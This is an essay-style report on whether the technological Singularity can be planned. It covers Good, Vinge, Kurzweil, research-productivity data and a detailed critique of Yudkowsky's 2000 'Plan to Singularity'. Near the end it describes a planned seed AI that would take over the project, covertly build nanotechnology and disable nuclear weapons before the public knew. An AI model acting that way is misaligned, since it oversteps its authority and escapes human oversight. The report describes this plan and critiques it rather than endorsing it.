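# Can the Singularity be planned? Intermediate steps, institutions and the technology needed next

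## What it would mean to plan for the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change in human life that would follow. Most people who write about it have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, though some look to enhanced human brains instead. The idea predates the term. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) records that the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and would probably take control at some stage. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge with introducing the term in a 1983 article, and both Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with spreading it later.

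Much of the literature on the Singularity consists of predicted dates. Chalmers collected several: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, a singularity by 2021, greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and human-level AI by 2030. The first two dates have passed. A date alone is not enough to act on. Anyone who wants to hasten, delay or prevent the Singularity needs a plan, with a goal that people can work towards and recognise when they reach it. The word "Singularity" has three common senses, and some provide such a goal better than others.

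### Three senses of the word

One sense of "Singularity" is the intelligence explosion, an idea discussed before Vinge gave the word its present use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage before that condition, but a planner should include it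 because it makes control a second goal, in addition to building the machine.

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a decision to prevent the research.

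In Vinge's sense, the Singularity is a limit to foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". On this view, nobody can predict what a mind much cleverer than their own will do. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first, because their careful extrapolations now reached something unknowable within a few decades.

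*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) uses "Singularity" to mean a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this account, exponential trends in information technology lead to smarter machines, much longer lives and the merging of people with their technology.

People often conflate the three views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who belongs to Good's camp, separated them in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and pointed out that only their mild forms are compatible. One can consistently believe that change accelerates, that smarter minds will make the future strange, and that intelligence can be used to get more intelligence. The strong forms contradict each other. If smooth curves let us predict technology as far as 2099, then smarter-than-human minds cannot have made the future unpredictable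 or sped up progress beyond those curves by then.

Kurzweil's period makes the poorest goal of the three because it has no clear start, so it would be difficult to hold anyone to a deadline for it. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the forecasting project AI Impacts, reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, it then adds 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second each year, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 should buy 10²⁶, and a year's production should exceed all human intelligence a billion times over. Kurzweil places the Singularity at the later date because he judges the earlier change not yet profound enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive, and why any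 particular event should fall in the 2040s. *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

A failure of prediction is no better as a goal, because it describes what observers cannot foresee, which is not something anyone tries to achieve. Whether it also makes planning futile is a separate objection, discussed later. Vinge's paper does contain a usable goal, which is superhuman intelligence. He considered it the essence of the Singularity and wrote that without it there would only be a surplus of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

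Good and Vinge both describe the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. A plan can aim at this event or try to avoid it, because people can choose whether to bring it about. The threshold is hard to measure, but people can still argue sensibly about whether a given project leads there. A plan can also prepare for the intelligence explosion that Good expected afterwards, but machines would carry out most of it. In what follows, "the Singularity" means both the event and the change that comes after it.

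### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, connects Good's first machine to his explosion. Examples would include a single program that rewrites itself or a group of AI systems that carry out the research behind their successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this process "cognitive reinvestment", by analogy with an investor who puts the returns back into the fund.

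AI systems could contribute usefully to their own improvement for years without an intelligence explosion. In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky says an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each fission in a critical mass triggers more than one other. If that average, k, is constant and below 1, a single improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements in all, counting itself, and then the chain dies out. The total is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, only physics limits the total.

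Gains in speed make the projected growth more extreme. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and a tenth more intelligent. If each generation does the same, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Only this scenario would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics forbid it, and Kurzweil also expects growth rates to stay finite, though very high.

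A planner also needs to know which part of the work machines have taken over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that improves chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first, and it has the shortest delays because each cycle requires training a new model. Chip production will probably come last because each cycle requires building factories. "AI improves AI" is therefore too coarse to be a single milestone, meaning an intermediate result with a stated test.

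### Emulated brains and enhanced people

AI is only one candidate for the greater intelligence. Vinge listed four: computers, large networks together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whole brain emulation, running a detailed computer model of a particular brain, is another. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways people could stop relying on biological brains: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning it, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing it. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) applies Good's feedback loop to living people, who would edit their own genes and use the gains to edit them better.

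"Post-human transition" is the broader term for all of these. It means a change after which the most capable minds are AIs, emulated brains or enhanced people, rather than unmodified humans.

Emulation shows why the threshold needs to be defined carefully. A faithful copy of an ordinary brain, running at ordinary speed, is no more intelligent than its original. According to a report in The New Atlantis, Chalmers has argued that an intelligence explosion needs an "extendible" method, one that can keep producing greater intelligence, and that emulation alone is not one. A copy running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would produce much insight, since a dog's mind running at very high speed might think for a thousand years and still have only a dog's thoughts. Chalmers likewise does not count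 extra speed as extra intelligence. I think a fast emulation of a good engineer would still change a great deal, and a plan that aims at emulation has to state whether speed alone meets the threshold.

### Forecasts and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, while a plan is an ordered set of steps meant to make an outcome more likely. For example, "AI by 2045 on present trends" is a forecast, and "Fund these projects so that it comes earlier, later or more safely" is a plan. We can check a forecast by waiting, but to check a plan we also have to estimate what would have happened without it, which is much harder.

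A forecast of the Singularity and a case for working toward it often appear in the same text. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which is a reason to build one. It also puts the chance of such a machine being built in the twentieth century at better than even. That forecast failed, but its failure does not affect the claim about survival. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and, later in the same paper, listed research projects that might produce it by amplifying human minds.

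Plans still need forecasts, because a planner has to guess what everyone else will do. Kurzweil compares inventing to surfing, in that the inventor has to anticipate the wave and catch it, and says most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. In this comparison, inventors choose when to act but have no effect on the wave. Vinge thought people had more influence. He believed the Singularity would come if it was possible at all, but he added that "we are the initiators" and can set its initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may be hard to identify.

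Chalmers's defeaters leave even more room for planning, since they include a decision to prevent the research. A plan to halt AI development is a plan to create such a defeater, and it needs steps and tests as much as a plan to build AI does. Vinge expected a halt to fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. His point about competition is serious, but the bans he mentions in support come from fiction, and the argument alone does not show that no agreement could hold.

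Whether anyone can plan for the Singularity and whether anyone should pursue it are separate questions, and this report answers both. Chalmers lists possible outcomes ranging from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race. A sound account of the intermediate steps is as useful to readers who fear extinction as to those who hope for cures, because it shows where the work could stop.

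### Four questions for any plan

1. Would we recognise the goal if we reached it?
2. Can each step be reached from the one before?
3. Does each step attract the people and money it needs?
4. Is there a test that shows the step is done?

An early sketch by Good (1962) is a convenient test case. The human form took only a small part of evolutionary time to develop, so he suggested that the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

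In principle, the end of this chain is fairly easy to recognise, because engineers could compare the new design with their own, but real cases may be less clear. Chalmers's argument has to assume that a single measure can rank all systems by intelligence, and he admits that someone might reject this assumption. If a machine beat every human at some tasks and failed at others, people would argue over whether they had reached the end of the chain. They might also reach it by accident. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting parameters. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, raises the possibility that recombining existing software and hardware modules could produce a general intelligence that nobody designed.

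Good gives relative costs for getting from lizard to baby and from baby to Newton, but he introduces the lizard only with "if we could build", even though he says most of the difficulty lies there. Each later step could look sound, and the plan would still not show how to reach the lizard from the present.

It is also not obvious who would pay for an artificial lizard. Vinge's projects had clearer incentives. One was to let people use computers and networks without sitting at a desk, which he said had such plain economic advantages that much effort was already going into it. Another was to let teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. There was no similar market for this, so the tournaments were meant to provide the incentive, as he thought tournaments open to computers had already done for AI.

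The lizard's greatest weakness as an intermediate step is that it would be hard to test. Good described it as totally unable to play draughts, so the game could not have shown its intelligence, and "latent" intelligence is by definition not visible. Kurzweil was more exact about one of his intermediate results. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a human in conversation, by 2029, and he made a bet on it. Such a bet requires both sides to agree beforehand on what would settle it.

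## Whether technology advances without deliberate effort

A plan for the Singularity is pointless if the Singularity will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does. Some writers come close to saying this, and others reply that technology improves only because people work on it. Both sides tend to run three claims together:

- Technology stops improving if people stop working on it.
- Progress towards the Singularity stops if nobody has a plan that aims at it.
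- Particular people can change when the Singularity comes, or which technology comes first.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Chips, for example, depend on the hard work of engineers but not on a plan for the Singularity, since few of those engineers are trying to create a superhuman mind.

### The work behind progress

The best-known argument that technology advances without deliberate effort is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces better methods and the next stage starts from them, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but another then replaces it, in what he calls a paradigm shift, and growth continues.

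Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 bought. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, was the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 engineers would be unable to shrink transistors any further and some other technology would take over. A critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), describes the law as a supposed proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

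Kurzweil's law still includes effort, however. In one of its steps, people put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up growth again. He claims that the workers and the money will keep coming because each improvement makes the next one more worth paying for. That has been true of computing for a long time, but the incentives can change. The chart also leaves out machines that never became famous, and four changes of technology are a small basis for predicting a fifth.

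The investor Peter Thiel takes the opposite view. In an excerpt from his book *Zero to One*, which Fortune published in 2014, he writes that new technology "has never been an automatic feature of history". He says people made only fitful advances for 10,000 years, then relentless ones from the steam engine of the 1760s until about 1970, and that only computers and communications have improved dramatically since. People in the late 1960s looked forward to a four-day working week and holidays on the moon, and Thiel thinks they were wrong to expect these things to come automatically.

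He also thinks delay is dangerous. According to The New Atlantis, he said in a 2009 talk that the worst scenario might be a Singularity that takes too long, because lenders have already bet on future growth. The reporter compared this to a poker player arguing that his pair of threes should beat a flush because he had already set the winnings aside for rent.

Thiel's history includes long periods of slow progress, which is evidence against any law of steady acceleration. It is weaker evidence about whether progress depends on deliberate effort, because it does not measure how much work went into finding new methods. Medieval farmers and craftsmen worked hard, but mostly at producing things by existing methods.

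The entrepreneur Elon Musk goes further than Thiel. In remarks transcribed in Healthcare Economist's *Quotation of the day*, he says that technology improves only if many people work very hard on it, and that it will degrade by itself. His examples are the Egyptians, who forgot how to make the pyramids, and the Romans, who forgot how to build their aqueducts.

Neither of Musk's examples fits his point well. Egyptian kings built their largest pyramids before about 2500 BC, and by about 1500 BC they preferred hidden tombs cut into rock. Masons in that later period could still handle enormous stones, since they quarried and raised granite obelisks that weighed hundreds of tonnes. Kings seem to have changed what they wanted and would pay for. Many aqueducts in western Europe did fall into ruin after the western empire collapsed, as cities shrank and could no longer afford the maintenance. But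 the Aqua Virgo went on bringing water to Rome, with interruptions, through the Middle Ages. In 766 the emperor Constantine V had workers restore Constantinople's main aqueduct, 140 years after besiegers cut it. Roman concrete would have been a better example, since western builders largely stopped making it for centuries. Musk is right that a technology needs continual work, but in both of his cases people seem to have stopped paying for the work before they forgot how to do it.

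Economists have tried to measure how much work steady progress takes. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated research productivity, the rate of technical progress divided by the research effort spent on it. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth every year.

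Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is equivalent to steady growth of 35% a year, since ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35. For the working-paper version of 2017, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They found that research effort in 2014 was about 18 times what it had been in 1971. They took the growth rate as constant, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor:

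(35% ÷ 18) ÷ (35% ÷ 1) = 1/18

Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 over 43 years, a rate of ln 18 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.067, or about 7% a year (the published estimate is 6.8%). At this rate, the industry has to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep chips improving at the same pace. With the research effort of 1971 and the productivity of 2014, chip density would have taken about 36 years to double instead of two.

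The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted, though every version Bloom and colleagues calculated shows a large fall. When they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the factor dropped to 8. A broader measure raised it to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mainly reflects the growth of one company. The economists acknowledge that missing research by early firms that have since disappeared would exaggerate the fall, so they included several such firms.

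They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and got the same result, according to the blog Nintil.

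Most of the criticism concerns the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an early comment on the research, called this an odd baseline. Chips had already become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, instead defined an idea as adding a fixed number of transistors. The same data then show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life gained but crop yields in percentages, although both had grown roughly linearly.

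Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Someone planning for the Singularity would usually want to answer that question, because forecasts such as Kurzweil's depend on computing power doubling repeatedly. The criticism does more to weaken the general claim that ideas are running out.

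*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the slogan using data on patents at all US firms over 45 years. It finds that firms now get more patents for each unit of research, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady. The productivity growth that patents do not account for has declined. If this is right, research across the economy has not become less fruitful, and the slowdown has some other cause. The result does not overturn the chip example, though, because patent counts do not measure how much research it takes to double a chip's density.

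*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online essay, accepts the decline but disputes what follows from it. It argues that people get better at finding ideas while ideas get harder to find, and that in the long run the improvement in people's ability has usually been the larger effect. This is close to Kurzweil's view, and it makes his forecast depend on continued increases in research effort or efficiency.

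The dispute is about how much a given amount of research achieves, and nobody in it argues that chips would improve without research. Technology does depend on effort, and chips depend on it more than Musk's remark suggests, because a constant amount of hard work would have produced slower and slower growth.

### Progress without a common plan

People can supply the effort without sharing a goal. In *The Plan to Singularity*, an early proposal for reaching the Singularity by building an AI, Yudkowsky (1999) quotes a rule he calls Clemmensen's Law: "the existing system suffices to permit technological advance to the singularity". According to this rule, moderate reforms to society will not change the date of the Singularity much, and radical reforms will probably delay it because of the upheaval, even if the new system works better. He shortens the rule to "Don't meddle" and warns readers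 against getting sidetracked into politics and sociology.

Clemmensen offered the rule as an opinion, and Yudkowsky gives no evidence for it. But profit and rivalry could make it true, even if the people involved had never heard of the Singularity. A company that makes a better chip takes customers from its competitors, who then have to improve their own chips. A government that fears a rival's weapons will pay for research into better ones.

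In the chip industry, such motives push companies to improve their technology, but competition alone does not give them a shared schedule. A new generation of chips requires better lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), better light-sensitive coatings, new masks and new test equipment, all made by different companies. A supplier that is ready two years early has no customers, and one that is two years late delays everyone else.

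In 1992, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began bringing companies together to write a shared roadmap. By the end of the decade, industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its writers assumed that chips would keep improving at roughly the usual pace for about 15 years, and worked backwards to what each component would have to do in each year. They coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture something that met it. The red entries showed researchers where the trend would break unless someone found a solution, but companies still competed over what that solution would be.

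People disagree about whether Moore's law is a forecast or a plan. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Bloom and colleagues report that research programmes often treat Moore's law as a target. Kurzweil considers the law one case of a much older trend, since computers were improving exponentially before anyone made an integrated circuit.

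Moore's law seems to have begun as a forecast and become partly a plan. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965, 27 years before the first roadmap, so coordination on that scale cannot have started it. Once companies were setting their research budgets by the trend, however, its continuation was no longer evidence of what would have happened without a target. We also do not know how much the roadmap added to ordinary competition. In the late 1990s, leading manufacturers moved to a new generation about every two years, although the roadmap had assumed three, which suggests that rivalry sometimes had more influence than the roadmap.

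Either way, the companies were planning for denser chips. They cooperated because each expected to make money from the next generation, and they could check every few years whether they had reached it. The roadmap didn't require them to care how people would eventually use the computing power.

In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, Vinge described how this kind of progress might end before it reached the Singularity, though he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. In his scenario, nobody ever learns to write software that makes proper use of better hardware. Large automation projects fail spectacularly, customers lose interest in faster chips, and manufacturers slow development. Moore's law then fails even though engineers have not reached a physical limit.

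He then sketched three long-term futures. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War and eventually fight. In the second, humanity enters a long and prosperous golden age without superhuman minds. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. The second involves no disaster, so the Singularity could fail to happen in a world that was otherwise doing well.

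Demand for AI chips makes Vinge's route to stagnation look less likely than it did in 2007. But his reasoning still limits Clemmensen's Law, because profit supports a step only if somebody can sell the result, or at least persuade investors that they will be able to. If the route to the Singularity includes a step with no buyer, progress may stop there unless someone deliberately funds that step. So progress can continue for decades without a plan to reach the Singularity, but we cannot conclude that it will get there.

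### Individuals, dates and order

Even if someone would make the effort anyway, particular people might still affect when a technology arrives. The main evidence against this is that several people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know beforehand what it will be.

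Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* repeats the standard examples of independent discovery, which include Newton and Leibniz with calculus, Darwin and Wallace with natural selection, and Bell and Gray with the telephone. The light bulb is an extreme case. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history by Robert Friedel and Paul Israel that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. For computing, the most relevant pair is Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959. If either had chosen a different career, we would probably have had the chip at about the same time.

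The sociologist Robert Merton returned to the subject of multiple discovery in 1961 and found 261 cases, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. He also noticed that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, reasons that if inventions were inevitable, inventors should be interchangeable. He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton tested this using Ogburn and Thomas's list and found that inventors were interchangeable.

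These lists include only discoveries that at least two people made. To know how common multiple discovery is, we would also need to know how many discoveries only one person made. (Roughly) Daily makes the same point, noting that the number of examples shows that multiple discovery is not very rare but does not give the rate. *Progression of the Inevitable* adds that a convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history and getting the same result.

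Merton's own explanation also leaves room for human choice. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Inventors may be interchangeable once a field is crowded, but people decide which fields attract investigators, through funding, fashion and social need. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly argues that funding largely determines when human-level AI will arrive.

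Independent discoveries are also not always simultaneous. Merton mentions scientists who unknowingly repeated discoveries made years earlier. A gap of a few years hardly matters in a history of science, but it can matter a great deal to a planner who needs one technology to arrive before another. Yudkowsky's plan depended on developing AI before nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity. He estimated that at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, so he wanted to bring AI forward to 2010 at the latest and preferably to 2005. He called his timeline "interventionist" because it described how to change the future instead of predicting it.

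Yudkowsky's plan is compatible with the rule against meddling that he quotes in the same document if the rule covers reforming society but not building a technology directly. A small group could then work on a neglected problem without trying to change the economy or the government. But a planner who tries to change the order in which two technologies arrive needs fairly good forecasts of both. Yudkowsky's forecasts for AI and nanotechnology were wrong by years, and years were supposed to decide the outcome of the race between them.

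Individuals probably have the most influence over when a technology arrives while its field is small. An extra researcher or grant increases the total effort proportionally more when ten people are working on a problem than when ten thousand are. Early researchers can also affect the order in which technologies arrive by choosing which problem to make attractive to others. Once many well-funded groups are competing, adding or removing one changes the date only a little.

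Vinge's point about competition therefore applies to a single laboratory as well as to a ban. If a laboratory gives up a line of research that others are pursuing, it delays the result only slightly. A longer delay would require changing the incentives of every group that could do the work, for example through an agreement that binds them all or a limit on something they all need.

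## A worked example, the Plan to Singularity of 2000

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, when he was 20. It is as long as a book, whereas Good described his route from lizard to baby Newton in a few sentences. Yudkowsky believed that nobody had sketched a complete path before. He listed the technologies to build, in order, explained why people would adopt them, and gave a deadline and a budget. Little of it happened as written, but the plan is specific enough for us to see where it went wrong.

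Like Yudkowsky's "interventionist timeline", the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario with dates, meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It recommends that governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to speed up its arrival.

He defined success as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

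### Working backwards from a seed AI

The plan ends with a seed AI, a program that starts below human level, redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky had published a design for one in 1998. He thought building it would take far more original programming than any single project could manage, so he looked for earlier products that would make it feasible.

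Put in order from the goal to the present, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A seed AI has to understand and rewrite its own code, so somebody must first build an AI that can do this with programs in general.
2. That AI needs a large store of knowledge about how programs work, in a form that a machine can use.
3. Thousands of programmers would have to supply this knowledge, and most would do so only if the AI already helped them in their own work.
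4. The first products should therefore be an AI that makes programming cheaper and a programming language that suits it.

The early steps look modest because the plan grew out of Yudkowsky's idea for the language. Before dawn on 28 April 1999, he saw a path from that idea to an AI that could improve its own code, and from there to the Singularity. He then decided to write the plan.

Yudkowsky wanted the core software to be open source, meaning anyone could read, use and improve the code for free. His model was the World Wide Web, where small groups designed the basic standards and millions of others supplied the content. In *SITE*, the email that announced the plan, he described open-source AI as the spark for a whole AI industry (Yudkowsky, 2000).

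### The chain of technologies

The chain starts with Flare, a new programming language. The Singularity Institute (2001), which Yudkowsky co-founded to carry out the work, called it the first "annotative" language. Flare would store programs and data in XML, a text format that labels each item, so people can add new labelled items without disturbing the existing ones. For example, a programmer could attach a note explaining the purpose of a line of code, and another program could read the note.

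Yudkowsky expected programmers to adopt Flare because it would make some complex programs much easier to write, especially those that apply rules written for humans. In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute accepted that a new language has to be far better than existing ones to survive. The first version would have only 50 to 80% of the functionality so that it could spread quickly, and a complete version would follow. Programmers could start the AI work in Python, but Yudkowsky wanted to put most of the early resources into Flare because it was the easiest project to explain and hand over, and because he thought a young organisation needed an early success.

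Aicore, the AI itself, would be a general framework for reasoning. A developer would add a "domdule", or domain module, for each subject. The module would let the AI represent things in that subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts affect a goal, and invent designs that meet the goal. A company might write a module for cash flow, and Aicore would supply the planning and prediction. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in cash flow too.

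Programmers would write much of the knowledge in the first version, Aicore One, by hand. It would not be a mind and could not learn a new subject on its own. Yudkowsky hoped it would match Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from games to chip design. He advised against promising to replace human experts, because AI companies had often made that promise and failed. Aicore would instead find bugs, move programs between operating systems and translate data formats. He wrote that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have a strong reason to buy anything that made software cheaper. Their purchases would fund an industry that improved Aicore.

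Flare and Aicore would then merge in stages. Aicore would first help programmers in the editor where they wrote Flare code. At least a year later, a version called Flare Two would build Aicore into the language. It would turn each library, a collection of ready-made functions, into a module that also described the functions' purposes to the AI. The AI could then use the functions without step-by-step instructions and warn programmers who misused them. This would make systems easier for programmers to design and give the AI knowledge about software that previously only people had.

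Aicore Two would introduce the Planetary AI Pool, a shared store of what individual AIs had learned. For example, one user's word processor might discover that people who write dated entries like to have the date filled in, and upload that rule for another word processor to download and try. People would take part because their own software would improve. Yudkowsky worried that the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which nobody would have a reason to continue. Even if the pool worked, he expected it to apply more computing power to small improvements without producing anything more intelligent than its best member.

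He also wanted Aicore to encourage software that gives better results on faster hardware, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. People were starting to wonder whether they needed the newest machine, and a seed AI would need chipmakers to keep improving their products. Vinge described the same danger seven years later, when he imagined Moore's law failing because nobody could make good use of better chips.

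The next step was the self-optimizing compiler, an idea from Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary compiler translates a program from a human-readable language into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. The new one would use AI to translate in both directions and between any two languages. Companies could turn old programs that nobody understood into readable Flare, and Flare programs would run as fast as carefully written machine code. More important for the plan, an AI could read and optimise every part of itself, down to the machine code.

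Aicore Three would start to modify itself more deeply. In earlier versions, two modules might work together only if whoever wrote one knew about the other. Aicore Three would learn the connections itself and combine everything people had taught it separately. It would also replace parts of its own code. Yudkowsky gave little commercial reason for this step beyond the large gain in ability, and he expected it to destroy the market for packages of modules. He thought the result would be a superb optimiser that still could not do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation.

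Elisson, the seed AI, was supposed to overcome this limit. Its designers would explain every part of it, from the code to the reasons for the design, in terms it could use, and give it the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky wanted this research to begin years before it could succeed, as soon as Aicore Two had made AI mainstream. Companies would have a reason to invest because Elisson's smaller discoveries would improve the AI they already used.

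If Elisson showed enough promise, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer, perhaps spending a couple of million dollars for a few days' use. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly through human-level intelligence, since a mind that redesigns itself has no particular reason to stop at the level evolution reached. Elisson would then take over the project. Using basic equipment in the Institute's basement, it would develop nanotechnology within days and release tiny machines to disable nuclear weapons, all before anyone told the public.

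### Creating the potential for a step

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". One of its rules connects all the steps in the plan: "Before you can create X, you must create the potential for X." The rule justifies steps that do not themselves achieve the goal. For example, Aicore Three would probably not become a greater-than-human mind, but it would give the Elisson team an AI that could change itself and many programmers who knew how it worked.

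He applied the rule to organisations as well. Two paid programmers at a registered charity might not write much more code in the first year than part-time volunteers. But the charity could accept grants and hire more people, while the volunteers had no way to handle growth.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure potential directly. If Elisson failed, its designers might conclude that Aicore needed a few more years of improvement, or that the whole approach was wrong, and the rule would not help them decide which. The rule is more useful when the potential is something they can count, such as money, users or trained programmers.

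### How the plan set its deadline

Yudkowsky set the deadline by comparing "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) dates. A technology's CRNS date is when it would arrive if work continued at the present pace and none of the other technologies on his list came first. His date for AI therefore assumed that nobody had computers built with nanotechnology.

He started from a prediction by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, that it would arrive in 2015. After adjusting for later progress, he gave it an even chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and new investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (whole brain emulation) at 2040.

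To arrive before nanotechnological weapons, AI had to be sped up by about ten years and uploading by about thirty. He chose AI for this reason and because he thought it was easier to speed up, since it was easy to invest in. With his target of 2005 to 2010, he was in effect asking people to do twenty years' work in ten years at most, or in five if possible.

The plan doesn't show how Yudkowsky arrived at most of these dates, which he called his best guesses. His estimate that nanotechnology could arrive at any time from 2002 to 2020 also weakens the case for the deadline, because AI might come first without the plan, or second even if the plan finished on time. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested that the Institute could design survival stations in space in advance, or write a seed AI to run on nanotechnological computers, whose enormous speed would make up for its lack of intelligence.

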